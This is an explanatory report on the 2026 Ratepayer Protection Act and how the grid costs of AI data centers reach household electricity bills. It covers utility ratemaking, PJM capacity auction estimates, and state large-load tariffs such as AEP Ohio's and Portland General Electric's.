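# The Ratepayer Protection Act and the effort to make AI companies pay for their power

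## How the cost of new power plants and lines reaches household bills

The Ratepayer Protection Act was a bill in the US Congress about who should pay for the power plants and lines that serve very large electricity users, especially the data centers that run artificial intelligence. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced it in the House on June 18, 2026, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a Senate version on July 16. Supporters presented it as a way to make AI companies pay for their own power, but it would only have required state regulators to consider such a rule (U.S. House of Representatives, *Ratepayer Protection Act*, 2026). The House passed the bill on September 16 (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked it two weeks later (National Journal, *Democrats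 block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026), and it never became law. On December 3, President Trump signed a broader permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which has its own data center cost provisions.

Castor (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, described the worry behind the bill, which is that a large data center can require new power plants, transmission lines and local transformers, and utilities can pass the cost on to every ratepayer. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility's regulated rates, whether a household, a farm or a factory. A data center can raise rates this way, but a big new customer can also lower everyone else's rates. The outcome depends on how much the new equipment costs and how regulators turn a utility's spending into prices.

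### From a utility's spending to a price per kilowatt-hour

In the early 1900s the states gave electric utilities monopolies over their territories. In return, as Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) explain in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report from Congress's own research service, each utility must serve everyone in its territory and needs a state regulator's approval for its rates. That regulator, usually called a public utility commission, works from cost. It first decides how much money the utility has to collect in a year, the revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of state utility regulators, gives the basic formula:

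*Revenue requirement = (rate of return × rate base) + operation and maintenance + depreciation + taxes*

The rate base is what the utility originally paid for the equipment now in service, less depreciation to date. The rate of return is the percentage of that sum that the regulator allows the utility's lenders and shareholders to earn, though the regulator does not guarantee that they will earn it.

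Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation with a 40-year life, and its regulator allows a return of 7.5%. In the first year, ratepayers owe $2.5 million for depreciation and $7.5 million for the return, a total of $10 million before taxes and upkeep. The charge shrinks as the equipment ages. After 20 years, the rate base, which is the value on which the utility earns its return, has fallen to $50 million, and the yearly charge is $6.25 million. Ratepayers therefore pay for the substation over four decades instead of all at once, and the return over that time adds up to more than the substation cost to build.

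Regulators generally let a utility add spending to its rate base only if the spending was prudent and the equipment is "used and useful". The utility's return is a percentage of the rate base, so a larger rate base means more profit. According to NARUC, utilities generally care more about the size of the revenue requirement than about how it is divided among customers. If a customer pays for a line up front and the payment is nonrefundable, the regulator usually excludes that line from the rate base, so other ratepayers owe nothing for it and the utility earns no return on it.

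Regulators divide a utility's costs among classes of similar customers, such as residential, commercial and industrial, and set a common rate for each class. The utility submits a study that sorts its costs in three steps. It first assigns each cost to a function (generation, transmission, distribution or billing). It then classifies the cost by what drives it, which may be the energy customers use over the year, their demand at peak moments, or the number of customers. Finally, it allocates the cost among the classes. For example, if a substation's size depends on peak demand and households make up 30% of the peak, households might get 30% of the cost.

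Dividing costs among customer classes takes judgment. NARUC's manual lists cost causation as one guideline among several, along with avoiding sudden jumps in rates and matching costs with benefits, and it allows for some classes subsidizing others. The other classes must cover any costs that one class does not pay.

The regulator sets prices last, dividing each class's share of the costs by the quantities it expects the utility to bill. A bill may include a fixed monthly customer charge, a demand charge based on the customer's highest use in a short window (often 15 to 60 minutes), and an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour. Households pay mostly through the energy charge. Rates typically change every few years, but many regulators also allow riders, which are separate charges that recover a particular cost between full reviews. A rider can spread a cost over everyone or confine it to one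 customer. Energy Central, an industry site, describes riders that bill a large customer directly for the lines, substations and switching equipment built for it, whereas ordinary base rates would pool the cost across a class.

Rates depend on a utility's sales as well as its costs. If it sells more electricity with the same equipment, it spreads its fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. Lawson and colleagues note that regulators may lower rates when revenue exceeds costs.

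### Which costs the states control and which FERC controls

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, in which one company sells power to another for resale. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now exercises that authority. States kept most of the authority over retail rates, local distribution and the siting of power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) describes how federal and state authority is divided across generation, transmission and distribution.

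| Part of the system | What it does | Who controls the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Power plants produce electricity | State regulators, where the utility owns its plants; elsewhere, mostly wholesale markets under FERC's rules |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines carry power over long distances | FERC sets wholesale transmission rates, which generally pass straight into retail rates |
| Distribution | Low-voltage lines deliver power to homes and most businesses | State or local regulators |

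The split in the first row dates from the late 20th century. Utilities originally owned everything from the power plant to the meter, and in much of the Southeast and West many still do. There the state regulator reviews the cost of a new plant and adds it to rates. Many other states restructured their systems so that generators compete, and utilities or other retail suppliers buy power in a regional market. Regulators in those states cannot set the wholesale price, which someone has to pay, but they can still decide how to divide some of these costs among the state's customers.

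There are exceptions. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is outside FERC's authority over rates. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives generally answer to local governments or to their members rather than to the state commission.

A data center is normally a retail customer, however large it is. The law firm Pillsbury notes that regulators have treated steel mills and refineries the same way for decades, as end users under state oversight. Most data center developers also prefer to buy from the local utility, according to Lawson and colleagues, and those that buy this way use the same plants and lines as their neighbors. A bill that would change what data centers pay for power therefore has to work through about fifty state systems or change the boundary between state and federal authority.

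FERC's recent orders on large customers already test the boundary between wholesale and retail. On December 18, 2025, FERC found that the rules of PJM, the operator of the largest US grid region, did not properly define the service available when a data center sits beside a power plant and draws on it directly. *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*, an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, places that order close to the line between wholesale and retail. On June 18, 2026, the day Evans and Castor introduced their bill, FERC told the regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for connecting large customers were adequate or propose new ones.

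Federal rules have long been stricter for power plants than for the customers who use the power. A company that wants to connect a new plant must pay for the upgrades needed to connect it and put up money to show that it is serious, according to *GRID Savings Act*, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' summary of a separate bill. That bill would direct FERC to write similar rules for very large customers.

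### Capacity markets

In restructured regions, unlike under a traditional utility, a power plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons of the year may not earn enough from selling energy to stay open, even though the region needs it on those afternoons. Some regions therefore pay plants for being available, in addition to paying for energy. In PJM, which covers all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., an auction sets that payment.

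PJM forecasts the region's peak demand and adds a reserve. Plant owners offer capacity for a future year, in principle three years ahead, and PJM accepts offers until it has enough or reaches a price limit. Every accepted plant within a zone gets the same clearing price, in dollars per megawatt per day. The companies that supply retail customers pay for the capacity and recover the money from those customers. The price is supposed to rise to attract new plants when capacity is short and fall when the region has plenty.

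PJM's capacity auction cleared at $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in 2024 and $269.92 for the year after, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. For the year beginning in 2028 it cleared at $325, or about $119,000 a year for each megawatt. That was the most the rules allowed, and PJM still fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms as power auction results hit price cap* (2026). Lahvis and colleagues attribute the tight market to forecast demand, largely from data centers, combined with slow permitting, scarce equipment and investors who do not trust the rules to last. Capacity used to be one of the smaller items in the wholesale bill, but Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report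 for PJM* (2026) shows that it cost more than transmission in every month from June through December 2025.

Unlike the cost of a substation, the clearing price for capacity applies to old plants as well as new ones. When demand growth pushes the price up, suppliers serving customers whose own use has not changed pay more for capacity that already existed.

### Average cost, incremental cost and a worked example

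In ordinary ratemaking, the regulator pools the costs of old and new equipment and sets the same rate for everyone in a customer class, based on average cost. The incremental cost, which is the added cost of serving one new customer, can be far above or far below that average.

The cost of serving a new data center tends to be low where the grid has spare capacity and high where it is already full. Planners size the system for a few peak hours a year, so for most hours there is enough capacity for new customers, and a data center that can cut its use at the peak may need little new equipment. Accounting widens the gap between the cost of new and existing equipment, because the rate base values old equipment at its original price less depreciation and a new plant at today's price.

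A hypothetical utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs, which exclude fuel and are mostly the annual charges on plants and lines. It sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year. Spread evenly over those sales, the fixed costs come to $50 per megawatt-hour, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year therefore pays $500 toward them.

Now a data center with a peak demand of 500 megawatts connects and uses 3.5 terawatt-hours a year. That is steady use, about 80% of what it would consume if it ran at its peak around the clock. The utility builds the upgrades it needs and recovers 10% of their cost each year. (The substation's charge declined as it aged; here it stays at 10% to keep the sums simple.)

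| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales (TWh) | Rate for other customers, per MWh | Household's yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.000 billion | 20 | $50.00 | n/a |
| $600 million of upgrades, cost pooled | $1.060 billion | 23.5 | $45.11 | −$49 |
| $1.75 billion of upgrades, cost pooled | $1.175 billion | 23.5 | $50.00 | $0 |
| $2.5 billion of upgrades, cost pooled | $1.250 billion | 23.5 | $53.19 | +$32 |
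| $2.5 billion of upgrades, data center leaves | $1.250 billion | 20 | $62.50 | +$125 |
| $2.5 billion of upgrades, data center pays their full cost | $1.250 billion | 23.5 | $50.00 | $0 |

With $600 million of upgrades, the data center adds $60 million a year in costs, or about $17 for each megawatt-hour it uses. It pays the common rate of about $45, and the difference helps pay for the existing system, so everyone's rate falls. With $2.5 billion of upgrades, it adds $250 million a year, or about $71 per megawatt-hour, but the common rate it pays is only about $53, so other customers cover the difference.

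Existing customers break even when the incremental cost of serving a new customer equals the old average cost. At $50 per megawatt-hour, sales of 3.5 terawatt-hours bring in $175 million a year, enough to cover the annual cost of $1.75 billion of equipment at a 10% charge. People who disagree about whether data centers are good for ratepayers can both be right, because the effect can differ from one utility to another.

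### When the customer leaves early

In the table, households fare worst when the data center leaves. The utility still has to recover the cost of the lines and plants, but it has lost 3.5 terawatt-hours of sales. The $250 million a year now falls on the original customers, whose rate rises to $62.50, and the household pays $125 a year more than it did before the data center came. Even with the cheap upgrades, which cost $600 million, the rate is $53, and the household goes from saving $49 a year to paying $30 more than at the start.

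The industry calls equipment like this stranded. Because it depreciates slowly, most of its cost can still be unrecovered when a customer leaves. On the substation's terms, a customer that left after five years would leave behind about $2.2 billion of the $2.5 billion. Regulators can make shareholders take some of that loss by refusing to let the utility recover it, but often they have not. According to CoBank, a cooperative bank that lends to rural utilities, when paper mills closed in the Pacific Northwest, car plants in the Midwest and textile factories in the Southeast, utilities frequently spread the leftover costs through general rates to the remaining customers, who were often households and small businesses. CoBank says those losses were a large part of why ratemaking in the early 1990s turned more explicitly toward charging customer classes for the costs they create.

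The problem can also arise if a data center opens late, is smaller than planned, or never opens. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only about 50 to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to come online on time. If the invented utility builds the $2.5 billion of equipment and the data center uses half the electricity it planned to, the pooled rate is about $57.50, and the household pays about $75 a year more than at the start. Utilities can guard against this with minimum payments, exit fees and collateral.

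### When the data center pays the full incremental cost

If the regulator instead charges the data center for everything built to serve it, the data center pays $250 million a year for $2.5 billion of upgrades, or about $71 per megawatt-hour. The other customers still pay $50. This works only while the data center keeps paying, so the standard in the bill also covered customers that end their contracts and called for financial assurance, meaning collateral or an advance payment, before the utility built anything.

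The same rule looks odd when the upgrades are cheap. If the equipment costs $600 million, a data center that pays only its incremental cost is charged about $17 per megawatt-hour, while its neighbors pay $50. The neighbors are no worse off than before, but they miss out on the $49 a year that pooling would have saved each household, and the data center uses the existing system for free.

A regulator could avoid this by charging the higher of the incremental cost and the pooled average. Or it could charge the data center for its upgrades and a share of the old system. If that share follows energy use, the data center owes about $149 million of the original $1 billion, and everyone else's rate drops to about $42.50 per megawatt-hour, whatever the upgrades cost. With $2.5 billion of upgrades, though, the data center would pay about $114 per megawatt-hour, and its owner might well build somewhere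 else. The bill, as Evans and Castor introduced it, addressed the cost of upgrades but did not settle how much a large customer should contribute to the existing system.

Data centers can raise the capacity price for other customers even if they pay in full for their own lines and substations. Suppose the example utility is in PJM and its original customers have a combined peak of 4,000 megawatts. If data center growth across the region raises the auction price by $100 per megawatt-day, those customers owe another $146 million a year, or about $73 for the example household. Holding that price down requires adding new supply to the region or getting large customers to use less at the peak.

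## What the evidence says about data centers and household bills

In PJM, the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Chicago, data centers have added billions of dollars to what customers pay to keep enough power plants available. Nationally, though, prices have tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew quickly than in states where it shrank. Both results fit the break-even logic, because PJM has run short of power plants while other states have spread the cost of existing equipment over more sales. The studies also measure different things, and the data center industry paid for some of them.

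### PJM's auctions with and without data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that oversees competition in PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning each capacity auction without them. It subtracts their demand from the forecast, calculates what PJM would have bought and at what price, and attributes the difference in total charges to data centers.

Suppose PJM buys 150,000 megawatts of capacity at $300 per megawatt-day, for $16.4 billion a year, and that without data centers it would have bought 130,000 megawatts at $200, for $9.5 billion. Of the $6.9 billion difference, about $2.2 billion is the price of the extra 20,000 megawatts, which the data centers pay if they connect. The other $4.7 billion comes from the higher price on capacity that everyone else needed anyway.

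Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centers $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the summer 2026 auction, which bought capacity for the year beginning in June 2028. Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. If every data center in the latest forecast connects, data centers themselves will owe roughly $2.5 billion of the $6.3 billion at the clearing price of $325, and other customers will owe the rest. If many never connect, other customers will also owe most of that $2.5 billion.

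| Year beginning in June | All data center demand in the forecast (MW) | Part beyond data centers already running (MW) | Charges attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7,927 | 4,654 | $16.6 billion for 2025 and 2026 together |
| 2026 | 11,993 | 7,892 | (in the figure above) |
| 2027 | 17,071 | 13,018 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | 21,470 | 16,436 | $6.3 billion |

Politicians often use a smaller total. In June 2026 Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *Warner Sponsors Bill to Ensure Virginians Aren't Stuck Footing the Bill* (2026), put the cost at over $21 billion across three auctions. That figure also comes from the market monitor. Utility Dive, an industry news site, reported it as $21.3 billion, and it covers only forecast demand beyond the data centers already running. Including existing data centers raises the total for the same three auctions to $23.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's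 *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). Adding the summer 2026 auction brings it to $29.4 billion. Customers have not yet paid most of this, because the charges run from June 2025 to May 2029.

Nearly all of the estimated cost, $21.3 billion of $23.1 billion, comes from demand that PJM expects but does not yet have. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, Utility Dive reported.

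Forecast data center demand rose by a quarter between the last two auctions, but the charges attributed to it fell slightly, partly because the auction price is capped. Without the cap, the December 2025 auction would have cost $3.2 billion, or 20%, more, according to the monitor's analysis in Utility Dive. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand worsens the shortage instead of raising the price. PJM fell about 210 megawatts short of its target for the year beginning in 2026, 6,500 megawatts short for the following year and 6,800 short for the year after that.

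### What this means for a household

In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, including transmission. Monitoring Analytics estimated that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity charges. The $11.11 difference would add about $111 a year, or $9 a month, to the bill of a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, if suppliers passed it on in full and spread it evenly over every kilowatt-hour. Utility Dive (2026) reported a slightly smaller effect for the first seven months, $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9% of the wholesale cost.

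Some households pay less than this because their utility owns power plants or has bought power under long-term contracts. According to Power Magazine, PJM cautions that the $16.4 billion is not the total customers will pay, because the auction price does not apply to capacity that utilities supply themselves or buy through private contracts.

However, the monitor's estimate of 9% or 10% of the wholesale cost covers only the effect on capacity costs, not energy or transmission. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers have raised those costs too. Leaving out energy could matter a good deal, because it is the larger part of the wholesale bill and data centers use it around the clock.

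Sen. Mark Warner's office also cited a much larger forecast from NRDC, an environmental group, that data centers would add $70 a month to the average PJM household's bill by 2028 through capacity costs alone. That looks far too high given the auctions held since then. The two that cover 2028 each cost $16.4 billion, or $20 per megawatt-hour when spread over PJM's recent sales of about 820 million megawatt-hours a year. That comes to $200 a year for the same household, and data centers account for less than half of it. Households may pay more than an even share because they use more of their power at peak times, but the $840 a year that NRDC forecast would require a far higher price than the auction rules allowed.

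### How much of PJM's price increase is due to data centers?

The best-known industry-funded estimate is closer to the monitor's than it first appears. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), Beer, Chan and colleagues at the consulting firm E3 studied the jump in PJM's capacity price from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. They found that growth in demand, mainly from data centers, caused about half of the increase, and that changes to the auction rules and power plant retirements caused the rest. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for the work and reviewed it before publication, though E3 states that the conclusions are its own.

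Half of that increase is about $120, or 45% of the new price. The monitor attributes 46% of capacity charges over four auctions to data centers. The two calculations use different baselines because E3 measured the change over one year, while the monitor excluded all data centers, old and new. But the trade group's consultants and the market monitor agree that data centers are a large cause of the increase, though not the only one.

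In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis put most of the blame on PJM. They say they spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and how much each type of plant can contribute. They estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to its reconstruction and keeps the details of its method for subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

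Even if that estimate is right, the monitor's could be right too. When supply is tight, a modest change in supply or demand can change the price a lot. Removing the data centers might therefore sharply lower the price, and so might correcting the model while leaving the data centers in. Much of the same money would be included in both estimates under different causes, so it would be wrong to add the $12 billion to the monitor's total or subtract it.

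The monitor's method also assumes a fixed supply of power plants, and so far high prices have brought in few new ones. Only 525 megawatts of new or expanded capacity cleared in the summer 2026 auction, according to Power Magazine. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blamed an earlier shortfall on surging data center demand and global supply chain problems. Lahvis and colleagues add that worldwide demand for equipment has made new gas plants much more expensive.

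### The argument over the forecast

Because so much of the cost depends on future data centers, an inflated forecast would make ratepayers pay for capacity that nobody needs. In August 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, warned PJM in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* that its forecast might be too high. The office pointed out that Exelon, which owns several large utilities in the region, had cut its count of "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts to 11 in about seven months. PJM expects to finish a new forecast, with stricter checks on large projects, in February 2027.

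PJM's next auction comes before that. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay it until data centers had been taken out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability. Advocates from Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois then took the request to FERC. PJM still plans to take bids from December 9 to 15, with the price limited to between $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt-day (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

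Bowring would prefer to take data centers out of the main auction. They would contract for their own power plants, or PJM would buy capacity for them in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then no longer pay for a mistaken data center forecast. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for an extra auction to make up its shortfall, because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the auction.

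### Connection costs and special contracts

Data centers can also raise bills through the lines and substations that connect them to the grid. A large data center often connects at high voltage, so the utility may count the new equipment as part of its transmission system and recover the cost through transmission rates that all its customers pay. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined projects from 2024 in seven PJM states and found that utilities were passing on more than $4 billion in connection costs this way.

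The $4 billion is the cost of the equipment, not a yearly charge. If ratepayers cover 10% of it each year, as in the earlier example, they owe about $400 million a year. Data centers also pay transmission rates, so they cover part of that sum. The usual rules leave the $4 billion open to cost shifting, but households will pay a smaller amount.

The effect of special contracts on household bills is harder to measure. A utility that wants to attract a large customer may negotiate a private price instead of charging its published rate. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases for *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) and argued that these contracts let utilities shift costs to the public. A utility profits from building equipment, so it has reason to win the customer with a low price and recover any shortfall from other customers at its next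 rate review. Regulators often keep the terms confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the price with the cost of service. Martin and Peskoe make a strong case that utilities have the motive and opportunity to shift costs, but they cannot determine how much utilities have shifted.

### Retail prices across the states

Researchers who compare whole states report more favorable results. The consulting firm Bates White found that Texas and Virginia, which had the largest increases in demand, had the smallest increases in rates, while demand fell in California and New York, which had the largest rate increases. Beer and colleagues, who summarize that work, report that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research laboratory, found much the same pattern everywhere except in PJM. Rhodium Group, a research firm, also found that growing demand has accompanied lower prices nationally,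 because utilities use their existing equipment more fully, but it says proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM.

These correlations could exist even if data centers don't lower anyone's bill. Cheap power attracts data centers, so prices may have been low before they arrived. High prices can also reduce demand by encouraging people to install solar panels or use less power.

Average prices across all customers can also mislead, because they can fall without households paying any less. Suppose households in a state buy 10 terawatt-hours at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and new data centers then buy 5 terawatt-hours at 8 cents. The state's average price falls to 12.7 cents, but households still pay 15. Nationally, residential rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones, according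 to Utility Dive (2026), reporting LBNL's latest figures.

A before-and-after comparison avoids some of these problems. Researchers at Georgia Tech compared rates in some US counties before and after the first data centers arrived, and found a small average increase. Beer and colleagues think this finding needs more work before anyone applies it to today's large clusters of data centers. Their caution is fair, since a county's first data center may be much smaller than a campus built for AI.

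### Studies in which data centers cover their costs

The E3 paper's main claim is that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers subsidized data centers in the past. Beer and colleagues base this on 11 studies, some of which E3 conducted. For Virginia's legislative audit commission, E3 compared what data centers paid with the cost of serving them and found no past or present shift of costs onto households or small businesses. E3 also studied Amazon data centers in four utilities' territories and found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

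The Virginia result deserves weight because the state has more data centers than anywhere else in the world and a public body commissioned the study. The Amazon surplus would save each household little. At a utility that sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year, $3.4 million would save a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours about $1.70 a year.

Even data centers that cover their own costs can raise other people's bills by pushing up the market price of capacity, an effect that cost-of-service studies do not measure. Beer and colleagues acknowledge this in their introduction to power markets, but they expect the effect to fade as new supply arrives, unless permitting or grid connections delay it.

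The trade group's consultants also acknowledge that most of the studies are retrospective, that many rely on correlation, and that "research gaps remain and the risk is not absent". Their claim is therefore narrower than "data centers do not raise bills".

### Why the results differ from place to place

Virginia and New Jersey are both in PJM, but their rates rose by different amounts. Virginia has the most data centers and, according to the Bates White comparison, one of the smallest rate increases. In New Jersey, retail prices rose by more than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation between 2019 and 2025, according to LBNL's figures in Utility Dive. Virginia's main utilities still own power plants, which protects their customers from part of the auction price. New Jersey restructured its system, so its suppliers buy from the market. Customers in New Jersey can therefore pay more because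 of data centers in Virginia, an effect that won't show up in a study comparing each state's own demand with its prices.

Texas has its own grid and no capacity market, so forecast demand cannot raise prices there years in advance the way it does in PJM.

The period a study covers also matters, because the jump in PJM's capacity price took effect in June 2025. LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), the July edition of its regular update, uses data through 2025, so it includes only seven months of the higher price, and studies that end earlier include none. The older evidence mostly describes a grid with spare capacity, so it is a poor guide to what happens once that capacity is gone. In *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review, Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) warn that developers can build data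 centers faster than anyone can build the plants and lines to serve them, and that this mismatch could shift costs to consumers unless regulators, utilities and technology firms coordinate.

### Other causes of higher bills

Much of the recent increase in electricity prices is unrelated to data centers. In California, retail prices rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation between 2019 and 2025. This adds over $600 a year for a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours annually, more than five times the monitor's estimate of what data centers add in PJM through capacity costs. LBNL attributes much of California's increase to spending on lines and poles, a good part of it to prevent wildfires, Utility Dive reported. Utilities also sold less electricity in the state, which has a great deal of rooftop solar, so they had to spread their fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours. Maine's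 prices rose by more than 4 cents over the same period. In 2025, its customers were paying for repairs after the 2024 storms, credits to solar subscribers, and wholesale power, which had become more expensive along with natural gas.

In PJM, the total wholesale cost of power rose by about $38 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics. Energy accounted for $23 of the increase and capacity for $13. Energy was especially expensive in January 2026, at $155 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 to $82 in the following five months. Data centers may have caused some of the increase in energy prices, but probably not most of it, because total demand grew by only 2.5%.

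Democrats also blame the Trump administration for blocking wind and solar projects. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, released an estimate that continued limits on renewable energy would cost the average household $85 a year, and the economy $11.6 billion a year from 2027 through 2033. The committee published it in *Heinrich Releases Fact Sheet Outlining How Trump's Attacks on Renewable Energy Projects* (2026). The forecast depends on how many of the blocked projects developers would otherwise have finished. It also overlaps with the data center estimates, because new demand raises prices more when new supply cannot connect.

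More rate increases are coming whatever happens to data centers. Utilities asked state regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most in decades, and from 2021 to 2025 regulators approved 64% of what utilities requested, according to LBNL figures reported in Utility Dive. Some of those requests are for equipment to serve data centers, and many are to replace old poles and wires.

National averages hide differences among states and income groups. After inflation, the average retail price of electricity in 2025 was 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, and the share of household income spent on electricity is near its record low. But that share has risen since 2023, especially for the poorest fifth of customers. Between 2019 and 2025, it grew most in Washington, D.C., Pennsylvania, California and Maryland, all of which except California are in the PJM grid region.

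## State rules for very large electricity customers before Congress acted

State regulators were writing their own rules for data centers well before Congress took up the Ratepayer Protection Act. Most used a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms that applies only to very large electricity customers. By March 31, 2026, a public database listed 77 such tariffs and service rules at 60 utilities, according to N.C. Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Regulators had approved 51, and the other 26 were proposals. They were spread across 36 states, according to Collier (2026) of the Smart Electric Power Alliance, which helps run the database. Regulators approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, Utility Dive reported.

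Latitude Media, an energy news site, later used a stricter definition and counted only 18 states, each with a tariff written specifically for data centers that was approved or in effect. The states were evenly split between Democratic and Republican governors. The count matters because the federal bill exempted states that had already acted.

### How a large-load tariff works

Under an ordinary tariff, a customer that stops using power mostly stops paying for it. A large-load tariff makes the customer commit to years of payments before the utility builds anything. CoBank's *The state of large load rate design* describes a standard package of terms that now recurs across utilities. For example, at an invented price of $10 a month per kilowatt of demand, a data center that reserves 200 megawatts would pay $2 million a month at full use.

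The tariff sets a size above which a customer must sign the special contract. Latitude Media found a median threshold of 50 megawatts and a maximum of 100, so most of these tariffs cover smaller sites than the federal bill, which started at 100. A threshold gives developers a reason to request slightly less power than that amount. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), which sets terms for the utility Portland General Electric (PGE), weakens that incentive by making many customers below its 20-megawatt threshold pay a flat charge for their local equipment too.

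The contract lasts long enough for the customer to pay off a good part of what the utility builds, but rarely all of it. The Oregon commission's staff estimated that the equipment has an economic life of 50 to 70 years, while the longest contract in the order lasts 30 years.

During those years, the customer owes a minimum payment no matter how much power it uses. If the minimum is 85% of the reserved amount, the example data center owes at least $1.7 million a month. Without a minimum, a data center that needed only 80 megawatts would pay $800,000, and other customers could have to cover the shortfall.

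A new campus fills up gradually, so the tariff may allow a ramp-up period. If the data center reserves 50 megawatts in its first year and adds 50 in each of the next three, its minimum starts at $425,000 a month and reaches $1.7 million in the fourth year. A customer that leaves before the contract ends pays an exit fee. Because a bankrupt company may never pay that fee, the utility also asks for collateral, though it usually exempts companies with strong credit.

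The table compares the Oregon order with the tariff of Ohio's largest utility, AEP Ohio. The Ohio terms come from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* and Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

| Term | AEP Ohio | PGE, Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Above 25 MW | 20 MW |
| Contract length | 12 years, with a four-year ramp-up | 10 years at 20 MW, plus one year for each further 10 MW, up to 30 years |
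| Minimum payment | 85% of reserved use | 90% of reserved generation and transmission capacity, plus the full cost of expanding local distribution |
| Exit fee | Three years of payments | Remaining book value of local equipment, plus minimum payments for the rest of the contract or for three years, whichever is greater |
| Security | Half of the minimum charges, unless the customer meets strict credit standards | A high credit rating or collateral, plus a deposit of two years' minimum transmission charges |

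Oregon's exit fee is much larger than AEP Ohio's, though the minimum payments are similar. If the example data center left AEP Ohio after five years, it would owe about $61 million, assuming it had been paying the minimum. In Oregon, a 200-megawatt customer signs a 28-year contract. If it left after five years, it would owe the remaining 23 years of minimum payments, or about $497 million at the same invented price, plus any unpaid balance on its local equipment. PGE would refund part of that if another customer took over the capacity within three years.

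Minimums and exit fees make it expensive to reserve too much power, so a customer might reserve too little and then exceed its limit. Oregon therefore added a penalty for every hour over the limit, set at four times the transmission rate and one and a half times the generation rate. Amazon asked for a 10% margin before the penalty applied, but the commission allowed none.

### AEP Ohio's shrinking queue

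AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in 2023. By the summer of 2025, it had requests from 50 customers for a total of 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted a settlement among AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, and ordered the utility to file a data center tariff, according to the commission's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025).

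The tariff also changed how developers kept their place in the queue. They had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study of their project, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys. Developers that missed a deadline went to the back of the queue.

Requests for studies totaled 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites. In February 2026, AEP Ohio told the regulator that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, New Project Media reported. The queue had shrunk by more than 80%.

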